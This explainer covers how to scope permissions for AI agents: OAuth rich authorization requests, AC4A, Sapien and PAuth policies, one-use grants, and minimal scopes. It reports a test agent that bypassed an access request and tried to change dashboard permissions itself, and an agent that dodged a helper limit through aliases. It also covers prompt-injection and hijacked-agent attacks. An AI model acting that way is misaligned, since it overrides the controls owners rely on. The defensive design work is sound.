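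AC4A also works for agents that use a web browser, by hiding the parts of a page the agent isn't allowed to see. Here, anything the configuration doesn't mention stays visible by default. Sharma and Grossman chose this because most elements, such as headings and logos, need no protection. However, if a page redesign breaks the configuration, private data can become visible. They consider the need to write and maintain the configuration the system's biggest practical limitation.

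In the refund example, AC4A could express permission to refund order 4417, but it could not cap the amount, limit the permission to one use or set a deadline. An amount limit would need its own node in the tree, such as "checkout under $200", and permissions last until someone removes them.

### Writing the grant into a token request

OAuth has a standard format for requests more detailed than a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, define a field called `authorization_details` that a program can send when it asks for a token. The field contains a list of objects, each describing one kind of access. The refund could look like this:

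```
[{
  "type": "order_refund",
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "identifier": "order-4417",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "80.00"},
  "maxUses": 1,
  "notAfter": "2026-12-11T18:00:00-05:00"
}]
```

The authorization server shows the request to the user, who may approve all or part of it. The server then passes the approved details to the refund service, for example inside the token. The standard requires only the `type` field, but it also defines five optional common fields: locations, actions, kinds of data, a specific resource and levels of privilege. It has no common fields for a maximum amount, a number of uses or an expiry time, so `maxAmount`, `maxUses` and `notAfter` are invented here, and the shop's developers would have to define and enforce them.

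A server must reject any object with an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. If it ignored unknown fields, a request that misspelled `maxAmount` would produce a token with no maximum. Rejecting unknown fields doesn't help if the shop makes `maxAmount` optional and the agent leaves it out, so any field that limits access should be required.

An object requests every combination of the values it lists. For example, an object with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. An agent that should read contacts and write photos needs two objects, because a single object would also let it change the contacts.

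There is no standard way to tell whether one request covers less access than another. Permission to write may include permission to read in one API but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the comparison to whoever defines each type, so a server that issues narrower tokens needs code for each type, much like AC4A's `resource_difference`. The standard also gives programs no way to find out which fields a type has. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for servers to publish this information, along with error messages that explain what a rejected request was missing. This would be especially useful to an agent using a service for the first time.

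### Naming the principal and the resource

Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products, describes a test of an agent that could file requests for access to a company's dashboards in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Vuppala recommends that a grant name the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and one permitted action. Using an administrator's account or a shared service account would hide who acted.

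A grant should also be tied to a particular task. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compute a short code from the permitted scope and the identifiers of the task, agent and merchant. The signed payment approval contains this code. A checker recomputes it for each request and refuses the request if the codes differ, which prevents an agent from using one merchant's approval at another.

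For resources, the main choice is between identifiers and patterns. An identifier such as an order number still refers to the same resource after somebody renames a customer or dashboard. The difficulty is finding the right identifier, because an agent that guesses wrong gets a precise grant for the wrong resource. In Vuppala's design, the agent searches a catalogue limited to what the user may see, asks the user to choose if two dashboards match, and then uses the system's identifier throughout.

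A pattern can cover resources that don't exist yet, which a list of identifiers can't. This is convenient for an agent that processes new invoices every day, but the pattern also covers anything else that later matches it. In AC4A, a permission for `report.txt` in any subfolder of `home` would cover that file in the folder of an employee who joins next year. Patterns that exclude resources can also fail on new names. In Malik and colleagues' system, the rule that protects environments with names starting with "prod-" wouldn't protect one called "production-2". A sample AWS payment policy looks for the text "payment:process" anywhere in the caller's scopes, so a scope called "payment:process-preview" would also satisfy it.

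Aliases cause problems for both methods. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed one active helper but signs up for four free ones under different names. Every sign-up looks valid if the system counts helpers by name. They propose resolving each alias to a single underlying identity and refusing requests where that identity is unclear. Their system also counts across all grants from the same source, so a new grant doesn't reset the limit.

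### Separating read, write and create

Under AC4A's usual convention, "write" covers both changing and deleting. Sharma and Grossman point out that an agent given write access to a single day so that it can move a meeting could also delete a different meeting on that day. Applications can define "delete" as a separate action, which makes sense wherever deletion is hard to undo. "Create" is already separate, so an agent can add a meeting without permission to change or delete existing ones.

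Someone writing a grant also has to know whether one action includes another. AC4A assumes that actions don't overlap, but in an API where "write" includes "read", an agent granted "write" only to add entries to a confidential file could also read it. Read access may also reveal more than the grant suggests. For example, an agent that can see only some weeks of a calendar can learn about the others from a meeting marked "weekly".

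Permission to create a resource can be riskier than it looks, because the resource may come with its own permissions. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with administrator credentials and network access. Their design first quarantines new resources. Software looks up what each one can do, and a separate decision determines whether the agent may use it. A grant to create a resource should therefore also limit what that resource may do.

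### Conditions on arguments

Even a simple limit can have an error at the boundary. In AWS's sample refund policy, the stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Using the wrong unit can cause a larger error. If the refund tool takes amounts in dollars and someone writes an $80 limit in cents, the agent can refund $8,000. A grant should state the currency and the unit. Testing amounts exactly at the limit and just above it would catch both errors.

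A condition can use only the information available to the checker. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, conditions in the product behind that sample policy can use the tool's arguments and details of the caller's identity, and "resource" means the gateway through which the agent reaches its tools. The order number therefore has to go into the condition. The policy has no access to a clock or a count of earlier refunds, so another component has to enforce the deadline and the single use.

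A maximum may also be the wrong kind of condition. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that a $500 limit per payment doesn't mean an agent may pay $499 when its user asked for $100. If a shop overcharged a customer by $75, the condition should be a refund of exactly $75, because a maximum of $80 would let the agent refund $5 too much. A maximum is reasonable when the person approving the grant doesn't know the exact amount yet.

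Some amounts can't be known in advance. In one example from the PAuth paper, a user asks an agent to pay off a quarter of the balance on a Citi account from a Chase account. No fixed number in a token request can express this, and asking the user to confirm each payment tends to make people approve without reading. PAuth has the paying bank translate the task into a formula, here the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase allows a payment of $100 to Citi and refuses $101. In the paper's tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile calls. However, it depends on the user's request being unambiguous and on a language model at the bank translating it correctly.

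### Choosing when a grant ends

A grant can end at a fixed time, after a number of uses or when the task is finished. A fixed time is the easiest to enforce, because the enforcement point needs a clock but no record of past requests. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent complete its task. This requires a guess, since a grant that expires too early stops the agent halfway through, while a longer one gives a hijacked agent more time to misuse it. A deadline such as "Friday 18:00" also needs a date and a time zone. The enforcement point should check the time when the refund happens, because an agent may get approval at 17:59 and act at 18:05.

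A deadline doesn't stop an agent from using a grant repeatedly before it expires. Lan and colleagues simulated repeated and redirected payments under an earlier version of AP2. A checker that verified only the signature and expiry time stopped none of them, while their own checker, which also compared the task and merchant and recorded a one-time code for each approval, stopped them all. This result follows almost by definition, since a checker without a record can't distinguish a repeat from the original. It is more useful to know that each check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. The checker can delete each code once the approval expires, so the record stays small.

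AP2 now forbids a shopping agent from trying another purchase under the same approval unless it has received a rejection for the last one. On its own, the rule relies on the agent to follow it, and prompt injection could make the agent break it. *ActWithin* (2026) reports that AP2's implementation guidance adds conventional software checks around the agent's signing key to prevent overlapping purchases.

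A grant limited to one use needs a definition of "use". *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent approved to transfer $500 once. It receives a single-use token and makes the transfer, but the bank's reply gets lost, so the agent asks for another token and transfers the money again. Each token works only once, but the bank makes two transfers when the user approved only one. In 10,152 test runs with three families of models, agents frequently repeated a call when they couldn't tell whether it had worked.

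Xu and colleagues therefore count uses of the user's approval, however many tokens the system issues for it. The system keeps one record for each approval. Before acting, the agent has to reserve a use, and the system assigns that use a key. Only one request can reserve each use. The agent sends the key with the transfer, and the system marks the use as complete when the bank returns a receipt with the same key. If the reply gets lost, the agent retries with the original key, and the bank recognises it and returns the earlier result. If the bank ignores the key, the system can still limit how many uses it authorises, but a retry may move the money twice.

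Services don't always require such a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a shopping interface that requires one for ordinary web requests but makes it optional in its MCP version. In the paper's formal model, replaying a request without a key could repeat both the order and the payment.

The opposite mistake is to count every attempt as a use. If the refund service is down at 17:35, the agent's first attempt fails, and if that attempt counts, the agent can't try again. For the refund, "once" should mean one completed refund, and a retry with the same key should return the original result. Vuppala suggests testing this before launch by cutting off the reply after the service has saved a request, retrying, and checking that only one request exists.

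OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out a format for letting a merchant charge a ChatGPT user's card. It includes a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time, so it covers most of the six parts. The overview calls the payment "single-use", but the description of its `one_time` value rules out reuse for other purchases and allows use up to the maximum. That could mean one charge, or several charges for the same purchase totalling no more than the maximum. A grant that combines a number of uses with a maximum amount should specify which it means.

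A grant should also specify which limits a refund restores. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that buys a credential and gets a refund, but the credential keeps working. If the refund restored the agent's right to acquire a credential, the agent could buy another and hold two. The refund can restore the spending limit, but the agent shouldn't be allowed another credential until the first one stops working.

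Ending a grant when the task finishes comes closest to what the user wants. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues compare it to an escrow company, which can't take more money from a buyer's account after the sale closes. But relying on the agent to report that it has finished is risky, because a hijacked agent could keep the grant open by never doing so. A safer signal is an event in another system, such as an employee closing the customer's support ticket. Since that may never happen, the grant still needs a deadline. The refund grant should therefore end after one completed refund, when an employee closes the ticket, or at 18:00 on Friday, whichever comes first.

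Even then, the agent loses access only if none of its other permissions cover the same operation. In AC4A, someone may allow an agent to read October's calendar and later allow it to read the whole year. The agent can then still read October's calendar after the October permission is removed. AC4A warns about this overlap only if the permission for the year came first. Similarly, an agent that still has a role allowing refunds on all orders can refund order 4417 after the grant expires, unless the role only limits what grants can allow.

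## What different permission notations can express

A grant can include only the limits that its notation can express. An ordinary role can't cap a refund at $80, and AC4A can't limit a refund permission to one use. More expressive notations can do both, but their rules take more work to write and are harder to check.

### Five levels of detail

Notations differ mainly in what a rule may refer to. The table ranks them, with examples for a support agent at the same shop.

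| A rule may refer to | Example | Why a simpler notation can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | The agent may issue refunds but may not cancel orders. | |
| Arguments | It may refund order 4417 by at most $80. | A plain right to refund covers every order and amount. |
| Attributes and relationships | It may refund any order of the customer whose ticket it is handling. | An order number doesn't show whose order it is. |
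| Earlier calls | It may refund an order only after looking up the charges for it. | The refund request looks the same whether or not the agent looked first. |
| Values computed during the task | It may refund exactly the amount by which the charges exceed the price. | The order of the calls doesn't determine the amount, and nobody knows it when writing the rule. |

Most roles and OAuth scopes are at the first level. An RFC 9396 token request is at the second, because its fields can hold an order number and a maximum.

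Attributes are facts about the caller, the resource or the circumstances, and they needn't appear in the call itself. Relationship-based rules follow links between people and resources. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of a rule that tests whether the caller owns the folder containing a file. In the shop, software would follow the links from the agent to its ticket, then to the customer, then to the order. An administrator could list the customer's order numbers instead, but the list would be out of date as soon as the customer placed another order or the ticket moved to a different agent.

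The boundaries between levels depend partly on what other software records. If the shop's order system has a "charges checked" field, a rule about attributes can test it and have the same effect as a rule about earlier calls. But somebody has to write the code that keeps the field accurate.

### Role explosion

An administrator can use static roles to imitate a rule about arguments by creating a separate role for every combination of values. Suppose the shop has 2,000 orders eligible for a refund and wants limits from $10 to $500 in steps of $10. That makes 50 limits per order, or 100,000 roles for refunds alone. If 300 more orders become eligible each day, the administrator must add 15,000 roles a day. A $75 refund would still need the $80 role, which allows $5 too much. Setting limits at every cent up to $500 would avoid that excess, but the shop would need 100 million roles.

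This growth, known as role explosion, removes the main reason for using roles. According to *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024), roles reduce administrative work only if they are few compared with the number of users and permissions.

The shop could create each role only when an employee approves a refund. With 40 refunds a day, it would create 40 roles a day, each with one member and one use, so these roles would function as grants.

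Parameterised roles handle this better. *A Service-Centric Approach to a Parameterized RBAC Service* describes a role as a name with a set of parameters, such as a student role with a student's ID number. The shop would define a single role, `refunder(order, maximum)`, and assign `refunder(4417, 80)` to the agent. This reduces 100,000 role definitions to one, but it doesn't reduce the number of assignments. Someone still has to choose an order and a maximum for each refund, and reviewers have just as many choices to check.

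Role explosion is a good argument against using static roles for per-order limits, but not against roles in general. A parameterised role takes arguments, so it can express the same limits as a token request with fields for the order and the maximum.

### Comparing access control models formally

Counting roles shows how much it takes to write down a fixed set of permissions, but permissions also change over time. *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* (Tripunitara and Li, 2007) treats an access control system as a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. Each state determines who has access to what. An analyst can then ask whether a condition, such as Alice being able to read a file, could ever become true or will always stay true.

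Researchers compare two permission systems by building a simulation, which translates the states, rules and questions of one into those of the other. Earlier researchers who compared roles with owner-based schemes checked only whether a program could use one system to reproduce the behaviour of the other. Tripunitara and Li show that this test is too easy to pass. Under it, roles can simulate a scheme so complex that no algorithm can always tell whether a user could gain a given right, and a very simple scheme, in which only a file's owner can grant access, can simulate roles. The simple scheme would therefore be as powerful as the complex one.

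They therefore require a simulation to preserve the answers to security questions. A "reduction" preserves the answer to each question taken separately. A "state-matching reduction" also preserves the answers to combinations of questions, such as whether Alice and Bob could ever own a file at the same time. Let σ be the translation from system A to system B. For every state a that A can reach, B must be able to reach a state b such that

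q is true in a ⇔ σ(q) is true in b, for every question q

and for every state b that B can reach, A must be able to reach such a state a.

Tripunitara and Li applied this test to ARBAC97, a scheme that specifies how administrators may change roles. They compared it with a scheme in which every file has one owner, who can grant access or transfer ownership. A reduction exists, so ARBAC97 gives the right answer to each separate question. The translation needs one role for every pair of object and right, plus four more, or 8,004 roles for 2,000 orders and four rights.

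There is no state-matching reduction from the owner-based scheme to ARBAC97. In the owner-based scheme, a single step removes the old owner and adds the new one, so a file always has exactly one owner. A step in ARBAC97 can add access or remove it, but not both, so transferring a file from Alice to Bob takes two steps. Between them, the file has either two owners or none, depending on which step comes first.

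The same problem arises when one support agent takes over a refund from another. If the administrator adds the second agent to the refund role before removing the first, both can refund the order for a moment. Making both changes in one transaction would prevent this, but the scheme would no longer be ARBAC97. Tripunitara and Li leave open whether some reasonable way of administering roles would pass the stricter test. Their result shows a limit on how ARBAC97 can change access, not on whether roles can describe the access people have at any one moment.

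Garrison and Lee (2015), in *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations*, found that researchers define simulation so differently that their results can appear contradictory. They also note that the most expressive system may not be the most suitable. They advise an organisation choosing its first system to write down what the application requires, then check which systems are expressive enough. For agents, that means listing the limits the grants will need before choosing a notation.

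### "Not", "deny" and the order of rules

Two notations that offer the same conditions can still differ in what they can express, because they combine rules differently. Masoumzadeh and colleagues compared six kinds of policy. In all six, a rule permits or denies a request when all of the rule's conditions are true. The kinds differ in whether conditions can contain "not", whether deny rules exist, what happens when no rule applies, and which rule takes precedence when rules conflict.

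Suppose the shop allows a refund if the order is $100 or less, or if a manager has approved it. The two available conditions are "over $100" and "manager approved".

| Over $100 | Manager approved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | allow |
| yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | allow |
| no | yes | allow |

A notation that refuses by default, lets "deny" override "permit" and has no "not" can't handle all three cases. To allow the first, where neither condition is true, the policy needs a rule that permits everything. To refuse the second, it needs a rule that denies refunds over $100. But that rule also blocks the third, because "deny" overrides "permit" even when a manager has approved the refund.

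Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that this kind of notation can express every "convex" policy and no others. If a convex policy allows a request when certain conditions are true, and also when those conditions and several others are true, it must allow the request when the original conditions and any of the others are true. The refund policy isn't convex, because it allows the first and third cases but refuses the second.

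Adding "not" solves the problem, because one rule can then permit refunds that are not over $100 and another can permit refunds that a manager has approved. Another solution is to read the rules in order and apply the first that matches: permit if a manager approved, deny if over $100, permit everything else. Either method can express any policy based on the available conditions. An administrator could also define a new condition, "$100 or less", which means the same as "not over $100". Anyone using a language such as Cedar, in which "deny" overrides "permit", should check that its conditions can contain "not".

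Deny rules can make a policy shorter, but they can't express anything new in a notation that already has "not". Without a deny rule for orders under fraud investigation, for example, every rule that permits refunds has to include "and not under investigation", and somebody may forget to add it. But Masoumzadeh and colleagues warn that extra features complicate policies and make mistakes more likely.

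### Sapien: rules about sequences of calls

None of those six kinds of policy can make a refund depend on what the agent has already done, unless other software supplies that fact as a condition. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules specify permitted sequences of tool calls. Each policy is written as a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns. A full stop means "then", a plus sign between two calls means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times", and two vertical bars mean that two series of calls may alternate freely. Under `read_inbox . send_email`, the agent can't send an email until it has read the inbox.

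A policy can also save the result of one call and use it to check the next. An invented policy for refunding a duplicate charge might look like this:

```
list_charges(order="4417")@charges .
refund(order="4417", amount=PREDICATE(is_duplicate))

def is_duplicate(amount):
    amounts = [c.amount for c in charges.result]
    return amounts.count(amount) == 2
```

The first line lets the agent look up the charges for order 4417 and saves the result as `charges`. The second allows a refund only if the function `is_duplicate` accepts the amount, so whoever writes the policy doesn't need to know the amount in advance. If the customer paid $75 twice, the function accepts $75 and rejects $80. The sequence contains one refund, so Sapien would block a second.

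Sometimes a call fits a policy in more than one way. Suppose an agent has to find and forward an invoice, and also find and answer a message from Bob. After the agent's first mailbox search, the enforcement software can't determine which job the search was for, so it keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards a particular email, the software discards any possibility in which that email didn't come from the invoice search. It refuses a call only when none of the remaining possibilities allows it.

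A policy can also leave some permissions undecided until the agent has fetched more information. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien at first allows only the call that fetches the list, then has a language model write the rest of the policy from the list's contents. This is tighter than allowing every tool from the start, but anyone who can edit the list can change what the agent may do.

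Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a plain list of permitted tools for each task. They assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo and Toolathlon are collections of test tasks for agents.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 short tasks | 949 | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
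| Toolathlon, 108 longer tasks | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures come from one. The gap is wider on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, and a list of tools can't allow the legitimate use while blocking the misuse. The experiment didn't include a policy that limited arguments but ignored earlier calls, so it doesn't show how much limiting arguments and considering earlier calls each contributed. Sapien's model also had a second attempt to correct its policy, while the model that wrote the tool lists had only one attempt.

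More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien missed on each benchmark depended on meaning, which fixed rules can't assess. Most of these hid the harm in text that the agent was allowed to write, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. Sapien can use another language model to check whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but the experiment assumed that attackers could manipulate that model too.

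On Toolathlon, agents completed more tasks under Sapien, the more detailed notation, than under the tool lists. The model writing a tool list had to allow or forbid email altogether, and often forbade it, whereas Sapien could allow email to one recipient. On AgentDojo, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks under Sapien than with no policy.

### PAuth: rules that contain a calculation

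Sapien runs alongside the agent and assumes that nobody can bypass or tamper with the software that carries the agent's calls. PAuth puts the permission check in the service that receives the call, such as a bank, and treats the agent as untrusted and possibly controlled by malware.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues distinguish an operator from an operation. An operator is a tool, such as `transfer`. An operation is the tool together with its arguments, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. An OAuth scope usually authorises an operator, even though the user asked for an operation.

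One version of the quarter-of-a-balance task adds a condition: "If the balance on my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles it in five steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and software sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The banks never run this program.
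3. Conventional software extracts the parts of the program that determine the bank's own call. The result is a slice, which describes the call the bank should expect.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that contains the value and the expression that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, divides it by four and compares the answer with the requested amount.

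Chase's slice would look roughly like this:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

If a hostile message leads the agent to request $301, or to pay John instead of Citi, the call doesn't match the slice. Chase then asks the user about that payment. The agent can't substitute the signed balance of another Citi account, because its envelope would contain a different expression.

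A slice leaves out anything that has no effect on the call. If the user also wanted an email about the payment, the email would be in the program but not in Chase's slice. A slice can also combine conditions from several services. In one test, the agent has to buy the cheapest item under $80. The bank accepts the payment only if the amount equals the cart's total and signed records from the shop show that the item was within budget and that the agent added it to the cart.

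### How well PAuth works

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues tested PAuth on their benchmark AuthBench, which has 95 tasks adapted from AgentDojo and five new shopping tasks. PAuth blocked 634 adversarial calls, each of which changed an argument such as an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or would have skipped a condition such as the budget limit.

(Yan and colleagues' *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, also from 2026, has a different benchmark with the same name. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), that AuthBench is about working out the limits of an agent's permissions before it acts. PAuth's results say nothing about that ability.)

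PAuth's perfect score on the 100 harmless tasks depends on their wording. The researchers had rewritten vague tasks to include the missing details. For example, one user asked the agent to check and update next month's rent payment, and the rewritten task added that the payment should be $1,200. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 tasks and prompted the user for approval in the other 29.

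PAuth "blocks" a call by sending it to the user for approval, and never refuses one outright. It should produce far fewer approval requests than a system that confirms every payment, but it still relies on the user to read them and reject the bad ones.

Any correct slice would have rejected the 634 calls, since each departed from the task. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model can translate clear instructions into correct slices. The result is encouraging on that point, because two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors.

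Sharma, Jiang and colleagues assume that the server's model translates an unambiguous task correctly. They argue that a bad translation would usually cause an unnecessary question, because a faulty rule would permit a hostile call only if the call's arguments happened to match it. This is convincing for random errors, but less so when the agent's model and the bank's model misread a task in the same way. For example, a credit card's "balance" could mean the current balance or the one on the last statement. If the user meant the statement balance and both models choose the current one, the wrong payment goes through without a question.

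An agent can rewrite a vague task before the user signs it. For example, it can replace "the third address in my contacts file" with the address itself. A hijacked agent could insert the attacker's address instead. PAuth's design highlights the new text, but the user has to notice that the address is wrong.

PAuth's published procedure for matching calls to slices also doesn't count earlier calls, so a second request for the same $300 would apparently match too. The adversarial calls in the paper don't seem to include exact repeats. To block repeats, a payment under PAuth would need a separate one-use limit, which a Sapien policy gets from its sequence of calls.

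### Whether finer scopes could do the same

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues claim that making scopes finer can never close the gap between operators and operations, because arguments have too many combinations, amounts vary continuously, and some values depend on calculations across several services.

The first two reasons repeat the role explosion argument. They rule out a fixed list of scopes such as `transfer_up_to_500`, but not scopes with parameters. An RFC 9396 request can specify a payment of $100 to Bob without anyone listing all the other amounts and recipients. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues reply that each call would still need its own approval. But one request can hold a list of permissions, so a user can approve several payments at once if all the details are known.

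The third reason is stronger, because a fixed amount can't stand in for a balance the agent hasn't read yet, and a maximum would allow it to overpay. The agent could read the balance first and then request permission for exactly $300, but this would require a second approval. That is reasonable for one payment but tedious in longer tasks, and 26 of the 100 tasks in PAuth's benchmark need at least five calls.

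Even so, the third reason applies only to permissions with fixed values. RFC 9396 lets a service define its own fields, so a bank could define one that holds a formula and could accept signed balances from other banks. Sapien can express the same calculation by saving the balance and checking that the payment is a quarter of it. The claim is therefore right about scopes as services use them now, but too strong if applied to every possible refinement. The quarter-of-a-balance task requires a notation that can express calculations and a trustworthy source for the balance.

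With PAuth, the user doesn't need to write the formula, and the bank can verify the balance without trusting the agent. However, every participating service needs access to a language model and sees the whole text of the task, so a shop that takes part in a purchase would also see any unrelated errands in the same request.

### The cost of expressive power

An employee can read a role that lists three permissions and understand what it allows. To understand Sapien's refund policy, the employee would need to follow a pattern and a function, and know what the `list_charges` tool returns. PAuth produced between 3 and 12 rules for each task adapted from AgentDojo and between 13 and 24 for each shopping task, and few users would read 24 rules before making a purchase.

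Detailed policies also take longer to write. On Toolathlon, a model took an average of 148 seconds to write each Sapien policy, compared with 28 seconds for a tool list. Checking a call against the finished policy usually took less than a millisecond, so the initial delay matters most for short tasks.

Analyzing policies, including comparing two of them automatically, also gets harder. A policy with 20 yes-or-no conditions has to cover 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million. Masoumzadeh and colleagues proved that deciding whether a policy that uses "not" has an equivalent in the notation where "deny" overrides "permit" and "not" is unavailable is a co-NP-complete problem. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

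Sapien's functions can contain almost any Python code, so no program can determine in general everything that a policy allows. To find out whether a policy stopped an attack, Tiffany and colleagues used automated checks and an agent that searched for a way through, and settled the remaining cases by hand. The agent's search can find a way through a policy but can't prove that none exists.

More expressive power doesn't always make analysis harder. Tripunitara and Li also studied a general access matrix in which administrators can define their own commands for changing access. No algorithm can always determine who might eventually gain a right in that scheme. They compared it with a simple trust-management scheme in which one person can include another's group in their own. Efficient algorithms can analyze the simple scheme, yet it can express changes that the general matrix can't, such as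 giving someone access to an unlimited number of objects in a single step.

A shop can use different notations for different permissions. A role may be enough for reading product descriptions, and a rule about relationships can limit the agent to the orders of the customer it is helping. If an employee already knows the size of a refund, the grant needs only an order number, an amount, a deadline and a limit of one use. The shop can use rules like Sapien's only for refunds where the agent has to work out the amount, so that reviewers have few complicated policies to read.

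## Choosing the smallest grant that lets the agent finish

Several grants may let an agent finish the same task, and least privilege calls for the smallest. A grant's size is better measured by its footprint, meaning everything the agent could do with the grant, than by its number of permissions, because one permission may cover a single file and another a whole company's mail.

### Comparing footprints

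A task needs a set of operations, T. A grant is sufficient if its footprint contains everything in T:

T ⊆ footprint(grant)

One grant is smaller than another if its footprint lies inside the other's and the two footprints aren't equal. A sufficient grant is minimal if no sufficient grant is smaller.

Suppose the shop's support agent only has to look up the charges for an order, and the shop's software offers three permissions:

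| Permission | Footprint |
|---|---|
| `billing` | read charges, issue refunds |
| `read_all` | read charges, read orders, read staff records |
| `admin` | everything above, and change prices |

Each permission is enough on its own for the agent to finish. `admin` isn't minimal, because its footprint contains both of the others. Neither `billing` nor `read_all` has a footprint that contains the other's, so these two grants are incomparable and both are minimal. Least privilege rules out `admin`, but it doesn't determine whether to choose an agent that could issue refunds or one that could read staff records.

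The shop could avoid the choice by adding a permission that only allows reading charges. If a notation can name any set of operations, the smallest grant is always the exact list of operations the agent needs. An organisation with its own enforcement point can therefore restrict the agent to that list. But the software behind the enforcement point still needs a credential from the service provider, and anyone who steals that credential or bypasses the check can perform every operation the credential allows.

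You can't reliably infer which calls a permission allows from its name. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MiniScope* that Outlook's `Mail.Read` allows some calls that `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't, although the names suggest that it is a subset.

### How often there is no single smallest grant

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) looked for incomparable minimal grants in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's table covers 23,852 methods in 517 APIs and lists the scopes that allow each method. Any one of the listed scopes is enough to call the method, and 46% of the methods have more than one. Microsoft's table covers Microsoft Graph, the interface software uses to reach mail, files and other data in Microsoft 365. The table has 919 permissions and 22,305 entries linking them to endpoints, the addresses software calls to perform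 operations.

The tables don't list tasks, so Xu generated them. Each Google resource task includes every method for one kind of resource, and each Graph task is a group of endpoints whose addresses start with the same two parts. Xu also drew random sets of methods from the Google APIs.

| Tasks | Number | No unique smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a user's work account | 493 | 29.8% |
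| Graph, acting as the application itself | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a user's personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for a resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, two, three or five random methods | 25,020 | 3.4% to 4.0% |

Google's rate is lower because its scopes within each service are finer. These percentages describe the tables, and agents' actual work may need other combinations of operations. They also count some choices repeatedly, since the 147 affected tasks for work accounts involve only 51 different sets of competing grants.

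The tables show which methods a permission allows but not always which resources it covers. Xu argues that more detail could only make more permissions incomparable. That is true when comparing two permissions, but not necessarily when choosing one for a task. If one of two competing permissions turned out not to cover the file an agent needs, only the other would remain an option.

### The BigQuery example

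One of Xu's tasks is to read information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two scopes are sufficient and minimal:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Other methods | 142 | 504 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

An organisation that mainly fears a hijacked agent altering its data would choose the read-only scope. One that fears leaks might choose `bigquery`, which exposes far fewer services, especially if the agent can also send email to outsiders. (It is odd that a read-only scope has 61 methods that change something. Xu classified methods mainly by the type of web request, so some of the 61 may only read data.)

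Competing grants can differ greatly in how many operations they reach. An agent that edits messages in a Microsoft Teams channel can use a grant that reaches 6 operations or one that reaches 265. For managing Firebase projects on Google's platform, the options reach 248 and 12,247 operations. These cases are extreme, and the largest grant in a competing set typically reached two to four times as many operations as the smallest.

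In 41% to 67% of incomparable pairs, the clearest cause Xu found was that the permissions overlapped but differed in coarseness. Typically, the choice was between a coarse permission for a narrow area and a fine one for a wide area. The provider could remove many of these choices by adding a permission between the two.

### Ranking grants by risk

A risk rating is not always enough to choose the smallest grant, because permissions with the same rating can reach very different numbers of endpoints. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. An application that has to list and create OAuth permission grants can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft rates both at level 4.

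In the two main modes, both grants had the same Microsoft level in 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs. The same was true of about 61% of comparable pairs, where one footprint lies inside the other, and the difference almost disappeared when Xu counted each distinct pair only once. The levels are therefore too coarse to rank most grants, whether or not a correct ranking exists. Microsoft also marks permissions that need an administrator's consent, which can help distinguish between grants. In 148 of the 565 work-account pairs, only one of the two grants needed consent, and 90 of those pairs had equal levels.

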